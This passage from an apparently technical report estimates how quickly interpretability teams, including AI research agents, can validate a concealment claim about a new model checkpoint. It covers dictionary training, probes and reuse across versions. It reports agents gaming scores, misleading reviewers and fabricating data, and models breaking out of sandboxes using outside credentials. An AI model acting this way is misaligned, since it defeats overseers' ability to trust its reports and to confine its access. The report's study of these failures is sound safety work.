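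Unlike Wen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving agents a starting direction. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own. In a separate test on jailbreaks, they compared teams given five different human ideas, one shared idea or none, with seven runs of each. They measured the variety of recent methods in bits, where 0 means that all the methods belong to one family and 3 means that eight families are equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, and teams with a shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team ended near 0.4.

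The two findings may be compatible. Wen and colleagues gave their agents vague directions and reported that specific ideas written in advance worked much worse, whereas Chen and colleagues used specific ideas. Wen and colleagues also ran only one team per condition, so part of the difference they reported could be luck.

### How often the agents cheated

Chen and colleagues checked the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

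The true rate could be higher, because an AI did the checking and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Wen and colleagues list several kinds of cheating without giving a rate. Some agents worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, and others ran the code they were supposed to judge. The team had predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones after it patched the environment. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

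### Why these problems were quick

Both teams chose experiments that finish quickly. Wen and colleagues picked small models so that every training run would take less than two hours, and Chen and colleagues allowed about 30 minutes. Some interpretability experiments are that short. An agent that already has a dictionary can turn a feature up or down and read the result within minutes, but training a new dictionary on a frontier model takes far longer. Chen and colleagues expect a similar difficulty in their own field, where some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and observing them reliably could take many long runs.

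The agents also received a score without waiting for a person. Some interpretability work can be scored automatically, for example by measuring how well a feature's label predicts the passages where it is active, or by checking whether a method recovers the known answer in a testbed. Neither score is enough to determine whether a claim about the real model is true.

Even a good automatic score can mislead. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its winning method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made performance worse on the second. An agent rewarded only for a label's prediction score could similarly find a label that fits the test passages and little else.

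Someone has to check even an existing benchmark. Before the agents started, people inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research without a reliable score can look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

Some of the agents' training methods already relied on interpretability claims. One method in the weak-to-strong experiment, which scored 0.93, searched the strong model's activations for a direction that tracks truth and used it to decide which training labels to trust. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 24% of methods added or removed a direction associated with some behaviour. The scores measured whether training improved the model, not whether the directions represented what the agents thought they did.

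The main experiments also didn't have to wait for a new model, since both used existing open models. In a smaller trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data to correct an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 60 hours began when the checkpoint was ready, so a team that wants to check the concealment claim on the next version of a model also has to count the time spent waiting for that version.

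### Agents doing interpretability

For interpretability itself, there are first-hand accounts but no timed comparisons. *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of work with agents at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire gave its research agent, Scribe, a DNA model called Evo 2, a ready-made dictionary of the model's features, the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and an open request for interesting features. Scribe found several, including one active on the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported that feature. The rediscovery is good evidence that an agent can search a dictionary, though it would be weaker evidence if the earlier report was in the underlying model's training data.

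Scribe also steered an image generator by computing the difference between its activations for smiling and frowning faces and adding that difference to new images. In another experiment, it located groups of neurons that GPT-2 uses to recite the digits of pi. Goodfire found that agents worked much better in an interactive notebook, where they load a large model once and can then fix and rerun one piece of code. With ordinary scripts, they have to reload everything after a small error. The notebook therefore shortens each round of an experiment, whereas adding agents does not.

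The agents were too optimistic about their results. When a bug blocked an experiment, an agent sometimes invented data and plotted the trend it expected. Some agents described weak results as "meaningful signal" or emphasised the one input in a hundred that worked. Others accepted 100% accuracy caused by a mistake in their code. Goodfire attributes these faults to the lack of a test for whether an experiment is finished or correct. It now uses a second AI as a critic, and in one case GPT-5 found an error in code by Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are more than a year old, and Goodfire expected many of these faults to fade as models improved. Chen and colleagues' 2.4% figure doesn't show whether they have, because it counts attempts to cheat a score, not overconfident conclusions.

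Goodfire's researchers still had to plan the work, explain decisions that nobody had written down, supervise the agents and check their output. Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck to running more agent experiments. It describes the backlog as "shallow validation debt" because people can continue related work while results wait for review. But work that depends on a result has to wait for that review, so a team can't use the concealment claim in a release decision while it is still in the backlog.

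Goodfire has found that running several agents on one question suits research better than software. Software agents that build the same feature waste effort or get in each other's way, whereas research agents tend to try different approaches, and only one has to succeed. Goodfire also treats agreement between agents as replication, although copies of one model may make the same mistake. It most often starts parallel experiments as follow-ups to a successful first result, so the parallel work usually has to wait for the first experiment.

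### What happens as the number of agents grows

Several experiments have varied the number of agents, but mostly in other kinds of work. They tend to measure how good the result is after a given time or budget, rather than how long the agents take to reach a given result.

| Number of agents | Mean rating of proposals | Best rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 | 4.10 |
| 3 | 3.39 | 4.10 |
| 5 | 3.23 | 4.00 |
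| 7 | 3.19 | 4.00 |

In *AI-Supervisor* (2026), agents looked for gaps in existing research on ten tasks and kept the gaps that several of them agreed on. The mean rating peaked at three agents, and the best rating hardly changed. The extra agents mostly helped judge which gaps to keep.

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat one agent on three of four tasks. They scored 21% higher on a programming-contest problem but did no better at improving the training of a small language model, the task closest to AI research. Their progress also slowed, and their best score on the contest problem rose only 1.2% over the second half of the budget.

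Chen and colleagues saw progress flatten in longer runs too. Twelve agents, each with eight GPUs, spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. On a 72-billion-parameter model, the best score was 20.19 after one day and 38.66 by the third. The agents then submitted 112 more versions over 80 hours without improving on it. On a 32-billion-parameter model, they were still improving on the last day, though most of the gain had come on the first day. These runs kept the number of agents fixed, but they show that extra agent-hours can bring no further improvement once a search has levelled off.

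*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a curve to performance on machine-learning tasks. For $N$ agents working for time $t$, it is

$$P(N,t) = 100\,\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha \log(\gamma t + 1)\log(\beta N + 1)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants estimated from the data. Because of the logarithms, each further gain takes many more agents. To illustrate, set $\beta$ to 1 and suppose that one agent reaches 50 out of 100 in a given time. Three agents then reach 67, seven reach 75 and fifteen reach 80. The formula can't reveal a limit set by serial steps, however. Its designers required performance to approach 100 as agents are added, however short the time, so enough agents could finish any task almost at once.

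In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a team, with a leader that could bring in up to eight specialist agents. Across 12 benchmarks, the teams matched the average scores of a single agent that produced the same amount of text, in about a third of the calculated running time. If nine agents finish three times sooner, Amdahl's law implies that about 75% of the work can be divided among agents and that no team could be more than four times faster. This is a rough estimate, because the benchmarks are much shorter than a research project. The benefit also depended on training. Two other models did worse with the same team arrangement on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

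How agents share their work affects these curves. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialised roles wrote GPU programs that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from agents exploring independently. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where their agents shared results, the best score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each condition once, and repeated runs differed by more than this drop, so the forum's effect is uncertain.

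Equipment also has to grow with the team. *ENPIRE* (2026) gave each agent its own robot, and adding agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a working control program. *AutoScientists* (2026) kept the team fixed and increased the GPUs running experiments from one to two and then four. The speedup was less than proportional because each experiment needed only a few minutes of GPU time, and the agents' reasoning and data handling took as long as before. For a frontier model's dictionary, computation would take longer than the agents' work, so the agents would have to wait for it.

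None of these experiments, and apparently no other published one, timed teams of different sizes on the same interpretability claim. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. A thousand agents could work the 800 hours of the weak-to-strong search in 48 minutes, but a single training run could take nearly two hours. If the winning method depended on ten such runs in sequence, finding it could take almost 20 hours, however many agents worked on it. Wen and colleagues don't report how long that sequence was.

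## How long does it take to train a dictionary on a frontier model?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that training a transcoder for one layer of a small open model takes about three hours on one GPU. For the largest models, published accounts cover only parts of the process. Goodfire collected activations from one of them overnight, but available timings imply that training could take anywhere from a few hours to several weeks. The range is wide because training time depends on how many updates a run needs and how long each takes, and extra GPUs reduce both only up to a point.

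A team records a model's activations, shuffles them, trains a dictionary on them in small batches, repeats the training with other dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, and evaluates the results.

### Collecting and storing activations

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly half the length of English Wikipedia. At 100 tokens a second, this would have taken about a year. The company adapted software used to serve large models to many users and reached 14,000 tokens a second on each group of eight GPUs, so ten groups finished in six hours. A simpler method on the same machines would have taken nearly a week.

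More machines shorten this stage almost in proportion, because each text is independent of the others. A hundred groups of GPUs would need about 36 minutes, plus the time to load the model. The exception is text that the model writes itself, because a model can read an existing text all at once but has to write a new one token by token. Goodfire prepared such text beforehand and recorded activations while the model read it back. A model can write thousands of short replies in parallel, but it still has to write one very long transcript in sequence. This delay could matter for the concealment claim if the model conceals things only during long tasks.

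Teams often save activations to disk so that they can train several dictionaries on them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations from Google's Gemma 2 models for *Gemma Scope*. Eight billion activations from a single place in the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100,000 gigabytes. They estimate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs no more than a tenth as much as recomputing them. Storage also saves time, because a team that finds its dictionary too small can start a new run without collecting the activations again.

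Shuffling matters because neighbouring tokens come from the same text, so a batch of neighbours would be an unrepresentative sample. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million. They suspected that a complete shuffle would add little, though they didn't check this systematically. If shuffling in groups is good enough, training could start on the first groups while the model is still processing the remaining text.

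### Millions of updates in sequence

For each update, the training program reconstructs a batch of activations from the dictionary and measures the loss. It then calculates how to change each of the autoencoder's parameters to lower the loss, and adjusts them all slightly. The next batch has to use the updated parameters. A million-feature autoencoder for a model whose activations have 2,304 entries has about 4.8 billion parameters.

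Lieberum and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations. They trained their narrowest dictionaries, with about 16,000 features, on 4 billion activations, and their widest, with about a million, on 16 billion. The widest therefore needed

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}{4{,}096} \approx 3.9 \text{ million}$$

updates, one after another.

Training time depends on the time per update. Lieberum and colleagues measured 0.045 seconds per update for a dictionary with 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire on Goodfire's site, gives update times for wider dictionaries on a single H100, a data-centre GPU.

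| Time per update | Measured on | Time for 3.9 million updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 seconds | 131,000 features, eight TPUv3 chips | 49 hours |
| 0.127 seconds | 262,000 features, one H100, low precision | 138 hours (5.7 days) |
| 0.80 seconds | 1 million features, one H100, low precision | 868 hours (36 days) |

The first row overstates the length of the real run, because Lieberum and colleagues used only 8 billion activations at that width, which would take about 24 hours. The last row has the same width as their 16-billion-activation runs, but they would have split a dictionary that wide across many chips instead of training it on one.

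Chips can split the work of each update in two ways. Each chip can hold a full copy of the dictionary and process part of the batch, but then the chips have to combine the changes they compute for billions of numbers. Alternatively, each chip can hold some of the features, which needs less communication. Lieberum and colleagues used the first method for their narrowest dictionaries and mostly the second for the others.

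The time needed to move data eventually limits both methods. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe splitting a dictionary with 16 million features into 512 parts to train it on GPT-4. Assigning different layers to different chips, which speeds up the training of large language models, did not help because an autoencoder has so few layers. Gao and colleagues also warn that a naive program can be ten times slower than theirs at this scale, so poor engineering can waste most of the benefit of extra chips.

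Disk speed can also limit training. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than a gigabyte a second to keep one training run on Gemma 2 9B from waiting for data. They built servers that read each set of activations once and passed it to several runs at the same time.

### Larger batches

The most effective way to shorten the sequence is to put more activations into each update. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 in most of their experiments, 32 times as large as 4,096. At that size, 16 billion activations make about 122,000 updates instead of 3.9 million. If a team also had 32 times as many chips and communication between them added no time, each update would still take 0.045 seconds and the 49-hour run would take an hour and a half. The disks would have to deliver about 40 gigabytes a second to keep up. Without the extra chips, each update would take longer and the team would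 gain little.

In their tests on GPT-2 small, which is much smaller than a frontier model, dictionaries trained with different batch sizes ended with about the same error, provided the team tuned the other settings and trained until the error stopped falling. When they stopped training at a fixed amount of compute, batch size made a substantial difference. So the result supports larger batches for a laboratory that can train until the error stops falling.

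Some settings also depend on the number of updates. McDougall and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty over 50,000 updates, which would be about 1% of a run of 3.9 million updates but 41% of a run of 122,000, so a team that switches to larger batches would probably have to find a new schedule. Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, on small dictionaries and extrapolated to large ones. The tuning runs can happen in parallel, but the large run has to wait for them.

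A team can avoid this wait by reusing settings that worked before. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the activations from every layer to the same average size so that one group of settings would work for all layers, and they used the same learning rate for every run.

### How many activations does a large model need?

The length of the sequence also depends on how much data the dictionary needs, and published runs differ by a factor of 80.

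| Dictionary | Activations | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder for Gemma 3 4B | 0.5 billion | 32,768 | 15,000 |
| Low-precision tests on Gemma 2 2B | 0.5 billion | 4,096 | 122,000 |
| Gemma Scope, narrowest | 4 billion | 4,096 | 977,000 |
| Gemma Scope, widest | 16 billion | 4,096 | 3.9 million |
| GPT-4, 16 million features | 40 billion | 131,072 (assumed) | 305,000 |

The last row is based on the assumption that the GPT-4 run used the same batch size as most of Gao and colleagues' experiments. The GPT-4 run used 80 times as much data as the transcoder run but, on that assumption, needed only about 20 times as many updates.

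Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that larger dictionaries need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of activations needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of features to the power of 0.65, so a dictionary with sixteen times as many features needs about six times as many activations. Gao and colleagues doubt that this trend can hold indefinitely, because the amount of data per feature would keep shrinking.

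Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary on 40 billion GPT-4 activations, but they didn't have the compute to continue until the error stopped falling. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the dictionary's approximations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The dictionary missed a good deal of what GPT-4 computes, possibly including the feature a team is looking for.

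Goodfire trained an autoencoder on its 3 billion Kimi K2 activations and used it to steer the model's reasoning, but does not report how long training took. One pass over the data in batches of 4,096 requires about 732,000 updates, which would take between 9 hours and 7 days at the fastest and slowest rates in the earlier table. Kimi K2's activation vectors are longer than those of the small models behind these timings, so each update would take more computation. Collecting the activations took six hours, so training probably took longer unless Goodfire used large batches or many GPUs.

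### Cheaper arithmetic

Storing numbers with fewer bits also speeds up each update. Training programs usually use 32 bits for each number in the dictionary and for the running averages that guide its changes. chanind-goodfire cut the dictionary to 16 bits and the running averages to 8. With 262,000 features, memory fell from 49.6 to 22.5 gibibytes and the time per update from 0.179 to 0.127 seconds. Over 3.9 million updates, that shortens an eight-day run by a little over two days.

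The memory savings let a million-feature dictionary fit on one GPU, which was impossible at full precision. They required recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them, which made updates 1.3 to 1.4 times slower at the two smaller sizes where chanind-goodfire compared the methods. The million-feature run lasted only 200 updates, enough to show that training works but too few to show that the dictionary would be good.

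The low-precision and full-precision dictionaries performed indistinguishably on the benchmark's 113 classification tasks. But on unusually large activations, such as those at the start of a text, the low-precision dictionaries' error was 23 times as high. Randomly rounding some numbers up and others down reduced this to about twice the full-precision error and added 1.6% to the time per update.

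A second problem affected autoencoders that learn a separate threshold for each feature, as the Gemma Scope ones do. With the same settings, the full-precision version had 17 active features per token and the low-precision version had 70, and the difference did not show up in the training cost. Keeping the thresholds' running averages in full precision largely fixed this, though the evidence is one short run. A team that missed the problem would lose more time repeating the run than low precision had saved. All these tests used single layers of two models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

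### Sweeps and evaluation

Nobody knows in advance how many features a dictionary should have or how sparse it should be, so teams train many versions. The training runs for different versions and different layers are independent, so they can all run at the same time if there are enough GPUs. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity.

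A wide sweep trains dictionaries of several sizes at once, using more compute to save time. If a team trains one dictionary in two days, finds it too small, and then trains a larger one for two more days, the process takes four days. Training both at once would take about two. But the team has to guess the right range at the start, because if even the widest dictionary is too small, the next one has to wait for that result.

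Basic evaluation takes little computation. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens to measure how many features were active and how much worse the model predicted text with the dictionary's approximation in place. More thorough tests need more computation. For one test of whether features have a single recognisable meaning, Shabalin and Piotrowski used about 40 GPU-hours to record activations and made 50,000 to 80,000 calls to a language-model judge. These tests can also run in parallel.

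It is harder to decide which dictionary is best. McDougall and colleagues say that researchers still have no agreed measure of quality. In the low-precision results, the benchmark missed a 23-fold error on one kind of input, so one measure isn't enough. If a later test reveals a fault like that, the team may need to retrain the dictionary.

### Stages that wait for a finished dictionary

Some dictionaries start from the results of earlier runs. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries that cover several layers at once, because a model may spread a single feature across layers. These take a lot of compute to train, since the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. To shorten training, the team started from finished single-layer dictionaries. They went through these from the earliest layer onwards, choosing features and skipping any that closely matched one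 already chosen. During training, they allowed many active features at first and reduced the number to the target over 50,000 updates.

Starting multi-layer training from single-layer dictionaries adds a stage that can't begin until the single-layer runs finish, but it still reduces the total time. Single-layer dictionaries train faster and are easier to train in parallel than multi-layer ones that start from random weights. By the end of the multi-layer training, the features still resembled the ones they had started from, so much of the learning had happened in the first stage.

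McDougall and colleagues also gave a few dictionaries a short final round of training in which the language model ran as part of each update. This favours features that affect the model's predictions over ones that only help rebuild activations. The final round can start only after the main run finishes.

The claim a team wants to validate determines how many of these stages are on the critical path. To find a concealment feature in one layer of a chat model, a team might need one base-model run and a shorter chat-model run. Tracing how concealment develops from layer to layer may also require the multi-layer stage. Starting from a dictionary for an earlier version of the model could remove the base-model run, if the old features still fit.

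### GPU-hours are not elapsed hours

Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It trained more than 2,000 dictionaries, so each one took about 0.01% of GPT-3's compute on average. The total was large because there were so many runs, and a laboratory with enough chips could have done them all in parallel, in about the time the longest one took. The total is therefore a poor guide to how long a team would wait for one dictionary.

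Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemma Scope 2 required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first release, and has over a trillion trained parameters in total. The suite covers every layer of five models with up to 27 billion parameters, whereas most claims about a frontier model concern only a few layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used about 300 GPU-hours for runs and sweeps on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with a typical run taking about 3 hours. If these were all independent three-hour runs, they would take twelve and a half days on one GPU and three hours on a hundred. A thousand GPUs would also take three hours, unless the team split each run across several GPUs. The researchers roughly estimate that the whole project took 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours, excluding exploratory runs.

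A third kind of time is the wait for GPUs to become free. Suppose ten agents share 100 GPUs and each submits a 300-GPU-hour sweep. Together the sweeps need 3,000 GPU-hours, so the last one finishes after at least 30 hours, although one sweep alone would take three. Adding agents makes this wait longer because each new agent also submits experiments.

The published accounts don't measure time spent waiting for compute, but they show signs of it. Lieberum and colleagues designed their data servers to handle runs that fell behind because they crashed or lost their machines to another job. In Forethought's interviews, one researcher described a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. A laboratory can shorten the wait for an urgent dictionary by moving it to the front of the queue, but this doesn't shorten the sequence of updates within the run.

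### Doing without a dictionary

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team behind the release had deprioritised fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders. If another method can test the same claim, validation might not have to wait for a dictionary to be trained at all.

The alternative to a dictionary that takes the least compute is a linear probe, a classifier that uses one direction in the activations. To build one for concealment, researchers collect texts in which the model conceals something and texts in which it doesn't, record the activations, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. This is still training, but on a very small scale. For their main probing comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski used about 75 GPU-hours to record activations and several thousand CPU-hours to fit the probes. The probes are independent, so many CPUs can share the work. Shabalin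 and Piotrowski also cite an earlier finding that dictionaries didn't beat ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks.

A probe works only for a concept that a team already has in mind and can illustrate with labelled examples. Preparing these examples takes time, although the team can write many of them before the model exists. A team can use a dictionary to look for features it didn't expect, such as signs of a kind of deception nobody thought to test for.

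High accuracy can also be misleading. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether individual parts of a model could detect 1,500 common two-word phrases. The model's own neurons, which are intermediate numbers inside each layer, scored 0.988 on average, where 1 is perfect. But in the text where each chosen neuron was most active, the neuron almost never responded to the phrase itself. The chosen transcoder feature did respond to it for 75.6% of the phrases. The neurons were probably responding to something that often occurs alongside the phrases.

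Neurons could substitute for a dictionary, since they exist as soon as the checkpoint does. Researchers have mostly avoided them on the grounds that one neuron responds to many unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the 50 or so strongest neurons for each token and treated a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate features. When strongly active, these features were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but their weaker activations were more mixed.

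To replace part of the model with the selected neurons, the researchers also had to train a small correction for 10,000 updates. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders. The transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately and better represented narrow concepts such as the two-word phrases. It is unknown whether concealment is a broad enough concept for neurons to capture.

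Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the later layers of the models they studied, over half of the activity in the transcoders came from features that closely matched single neurons. Much of the training had gone into relearning what was already in the model. Transcoders that started from the neurons' directions reached the same error sooner, so neurons can shorten a training run even where they can't replace it. The main results come from models with 1 to 27 billion parameters that hadn't been trained as assistants. Frontier models often use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the paper has only preliminary results for those.

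A team could examine neurons and fit probes on the day a checkpoint arrives, while a dictionary trains in the background. If the early tests settle the claim, the team doesn't have to wait for the dictionary. Otherwise, the team has used more GPUs but lost no time.

The third option is a model that describes activations in words, like the one Anthropic used on Mythos Preview. This could save the work of labelling features one by one, but the describing model must first be trained to interpret activations. It saves time on a new checkpoint only if it trains faster than a dictionary, or if a describing model trained on an earlier checkpoint still works.

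## What has to wait until a new checkpoint exists?

A laboratory can train a dictionary faster with more chips and clear a review backlog by hiring reviewers, but neither makes a new checkpoint available sooner, because other people are still training the model. Only the developer can do that, for example by giving interpretability researchers snapshots before training ends.

Until the new checkpoint exists, a team can study the previous version, but what it learns is only a hypothesis about the next one. Anthropic tested several models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in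 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A team that had worked out why Mythos 5.1 broke out would have explained a behavior that was rare in Mythos 5.2.

### What a team can prepare

| Part of the work | Before the checkpoint exists | After it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Write it and run it on an earlier checkpoint | Fix whatever the new model breaks |
| Hypothesis | State the claim and the result that would refute it | Find out whether it holds |
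| Texts | Collect prompts that do and don't invite concealment | Record the new model's replies and activations |
| Testbed | Build it and measure how often the method fails | Little, unless the method changes |
| Dictionary | Train one on an earlier checkpoint | Measure how well it fits, then update or replace it |
| Interventions | Choose features, strengths and controls | Run them on the new weights |
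| Review | Agree on what evidence would be enough | Read the evidence and reach a verdict |

For the concealment claim, a team could have a candidate feature from the old dictionary, a set of test prompts and a written prediction ready when the new checkpoint arrives. Writing the prediction early also prevents anyone from adjusting it to fit the result.

### Project length and delay

Preparation affects the length of a project and the delay after a checkpoint arrives differently. The length is the time from the start of work to the verdict. The delay is the time from the checkpoint's arrival to the verdict, and it matters more to someone deciding whether to release the model.

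Let $P$ be the days of preparation, $R$ the days of work that need the new checkpoint, and $W$ the days between the start of the project and the checkpoint's arrival. Then

$$\text{length} = \max(P, W) + R, \qquad \text{delay} = \max(P - W,\, 0) + R$$

Suppose $P$ is 20 days and $R$ is 6 days. A team that starts on the day the checkpoint arrives needs 26 days by either measure. A team that starts 30 days earlier has a 36-day project and a 6-day delay. Starting early makes the project 10 days longer but produces the answer 20 days sooner.

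The speedup from adding agents also depends on how much preparation a team has left when the checkpoint arrives. If 4 of the 6 remaining days are serial and agents could do everything else almost instantly, the team that started late would go from 26 days to 4, a speedup of 6.5 times. The team that had prepared would go from 6 days to 4, a speedup of 1.5 times, and both would reach a verdict on the same day. Agents can therefore make up for a late start when the preparation can be split among them. They can't when the preparation is serial, as in training a dictionary on an earlier checkpoint, so that is the work most worth starting early.

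### What later training can change

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes snapshots taken at various points in training and variants such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The released model has had more training than the earlier snapshots, and that training may have moved the direction for a concept, added a feature, or changed how an existing feature affects behaviour, as Anthropic found in Mythos Preview.

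Behaviour can also appear partway through training. While Anthropic was training Mythos 5.1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, some computer-use tasks accidentally rewarded guessing credentials. The model then began cheating in related ways on tasks outside the training set. An interpretability team studying an earlier snapshot might have found no sign of this. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs, so a successor might not cheat this way either.

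An early snapshot can be stronger than the final model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi notes that the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Other findings carry over between versions. An outside tester saw Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, read files outside its sandbox in both near-final and final snapshots. The tester then discovered that Fable 5 had used the same exploit.

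How much a model's internals change seems to depend on the kind of training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared activations before and after further training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way. After reinforcement learning alone, similarity stayed at 0.9998 or higher. After distillation, which here meant training on reasoning text from a stronger model, it fell to between 0.79 and 0.96. These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and a frontier developer may use far more reinforcement learning, so the first result is weak evidence that a frontier model's activations would change as little.

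### Reusing dictionaries

McDougall and colleagues started their chat-model dictionaries from the base-model ones. They say this speeds up training, though they don't say by how much, makes it easier to keep the number of active features on target, and lets researchers compare each chat feature directly with the base-model feature it came from. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had also suggested that few features need replacing when researchers move a dictionary to a chat model.

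A team can also use the old dictionary without further training. Lieberum and colleagues tried this on 1,024 replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Replacing the model's activations with the old dictionary's approximations made its predictions only slightly worse than using a dictionary trained on the chat model did. The approximations themselves looked less accurate than that result would suggest. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of existing features and adds some new ones that hardly affect next-word prediction. If so, the usual test is a weak check on the concealment claim, because a feature that is active only when a model hides something would also have little effect on average.

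Other studies found that transfer usually works, with exceptions. Tsatsos cites a comparison by Kissane and colleagues on Mistral-7B, in which the old dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance and one trained for the chat model preserved 99.01%. But for the first version of Gemma 2B, the old dictionary rebuilt the chat model's activations poorly. Tsatsos also cites work by Galichin and colleagues on Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, where old dictionaries were 7% to 8% worse at rebuilding activations. The old features were still relevant but activated in different patterns, so a label written for the base model might no longer describe when its feature is active.

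The layer matters too. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Old and new dictionaries had nearly identical effects on the chat version's predictions at every layer tested except the deepest. A team that can choose its layer might therefore avoid the last few. Anthropic's dictionary for Mythos Preview covered a layer about two thirds of the way through, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card.

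A dictionary can fit a model well on average and still fit poorly on the one direction a team cares about. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared a base dictionary for Gemma with a version trained further on chat data. Both affected the model's predictions about equally. But the chat dictionary's reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original, an error of about 11°, while the base dictionary's had 0.86, an error of about 31°. A team that reused the base dictionary would have a noticeably distorted picture of refusal, one of the behaviours safety training targets.

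An old dictionary may also lack a feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) uses a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once, to look for features that exist only in the chat model. The crosscoder can report too many of them, because the penalty that keeps features sparse sometimes removes a feature's base-model half even though the base model uses the concept. The researchers therefore tested how well each supposedly new feature could rebuild the base model's activations, since a feature that rebuilds them well isn't new.

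One dictionary can serve many later versions of a large model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a dictionary with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, then applied it to conversations with post-trained versions. Dictionary training therefore did not delay the analysis of each version, but the analysis could find only what the base model's dictionary contained.

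A sensible plan for a new checkpoint is to run the old dictionary on it immediately, measure the fit on a small sample that includes texts involving the concept in question, and start updating the dictionary in the background. Even if the fit is perfect, the interventions have to be repeated, because the feature may have a different effect in the new checkpoint.

### Reusing probes

Retraining a linear probe takes little compute but requires labelled texts and the new model's activations, so it helps to know whether the old probe still works. Tsatsos tested this on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He trained a probe on each to separate safe from unsafe requests, then applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, a chat version and a distilled version. The 450 training prompts include safe ones with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process,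 so a probe can't succeed by relying on the word "kill" alone.

He measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Moving the probe to a successor changed the AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027 on prompts of types absent from the probe's training data, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on 2,474 prompts from other sources.

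The probes kept working even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. Based on the angle alone, a probe moved to one of the distilled models should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between the two groups (the cosine of the angle), but it kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was into directions along which the prompts barely vary, so that part did the probe little harm. A team therefore can't tell from the size of the rotation alone whether its old probe has failed.

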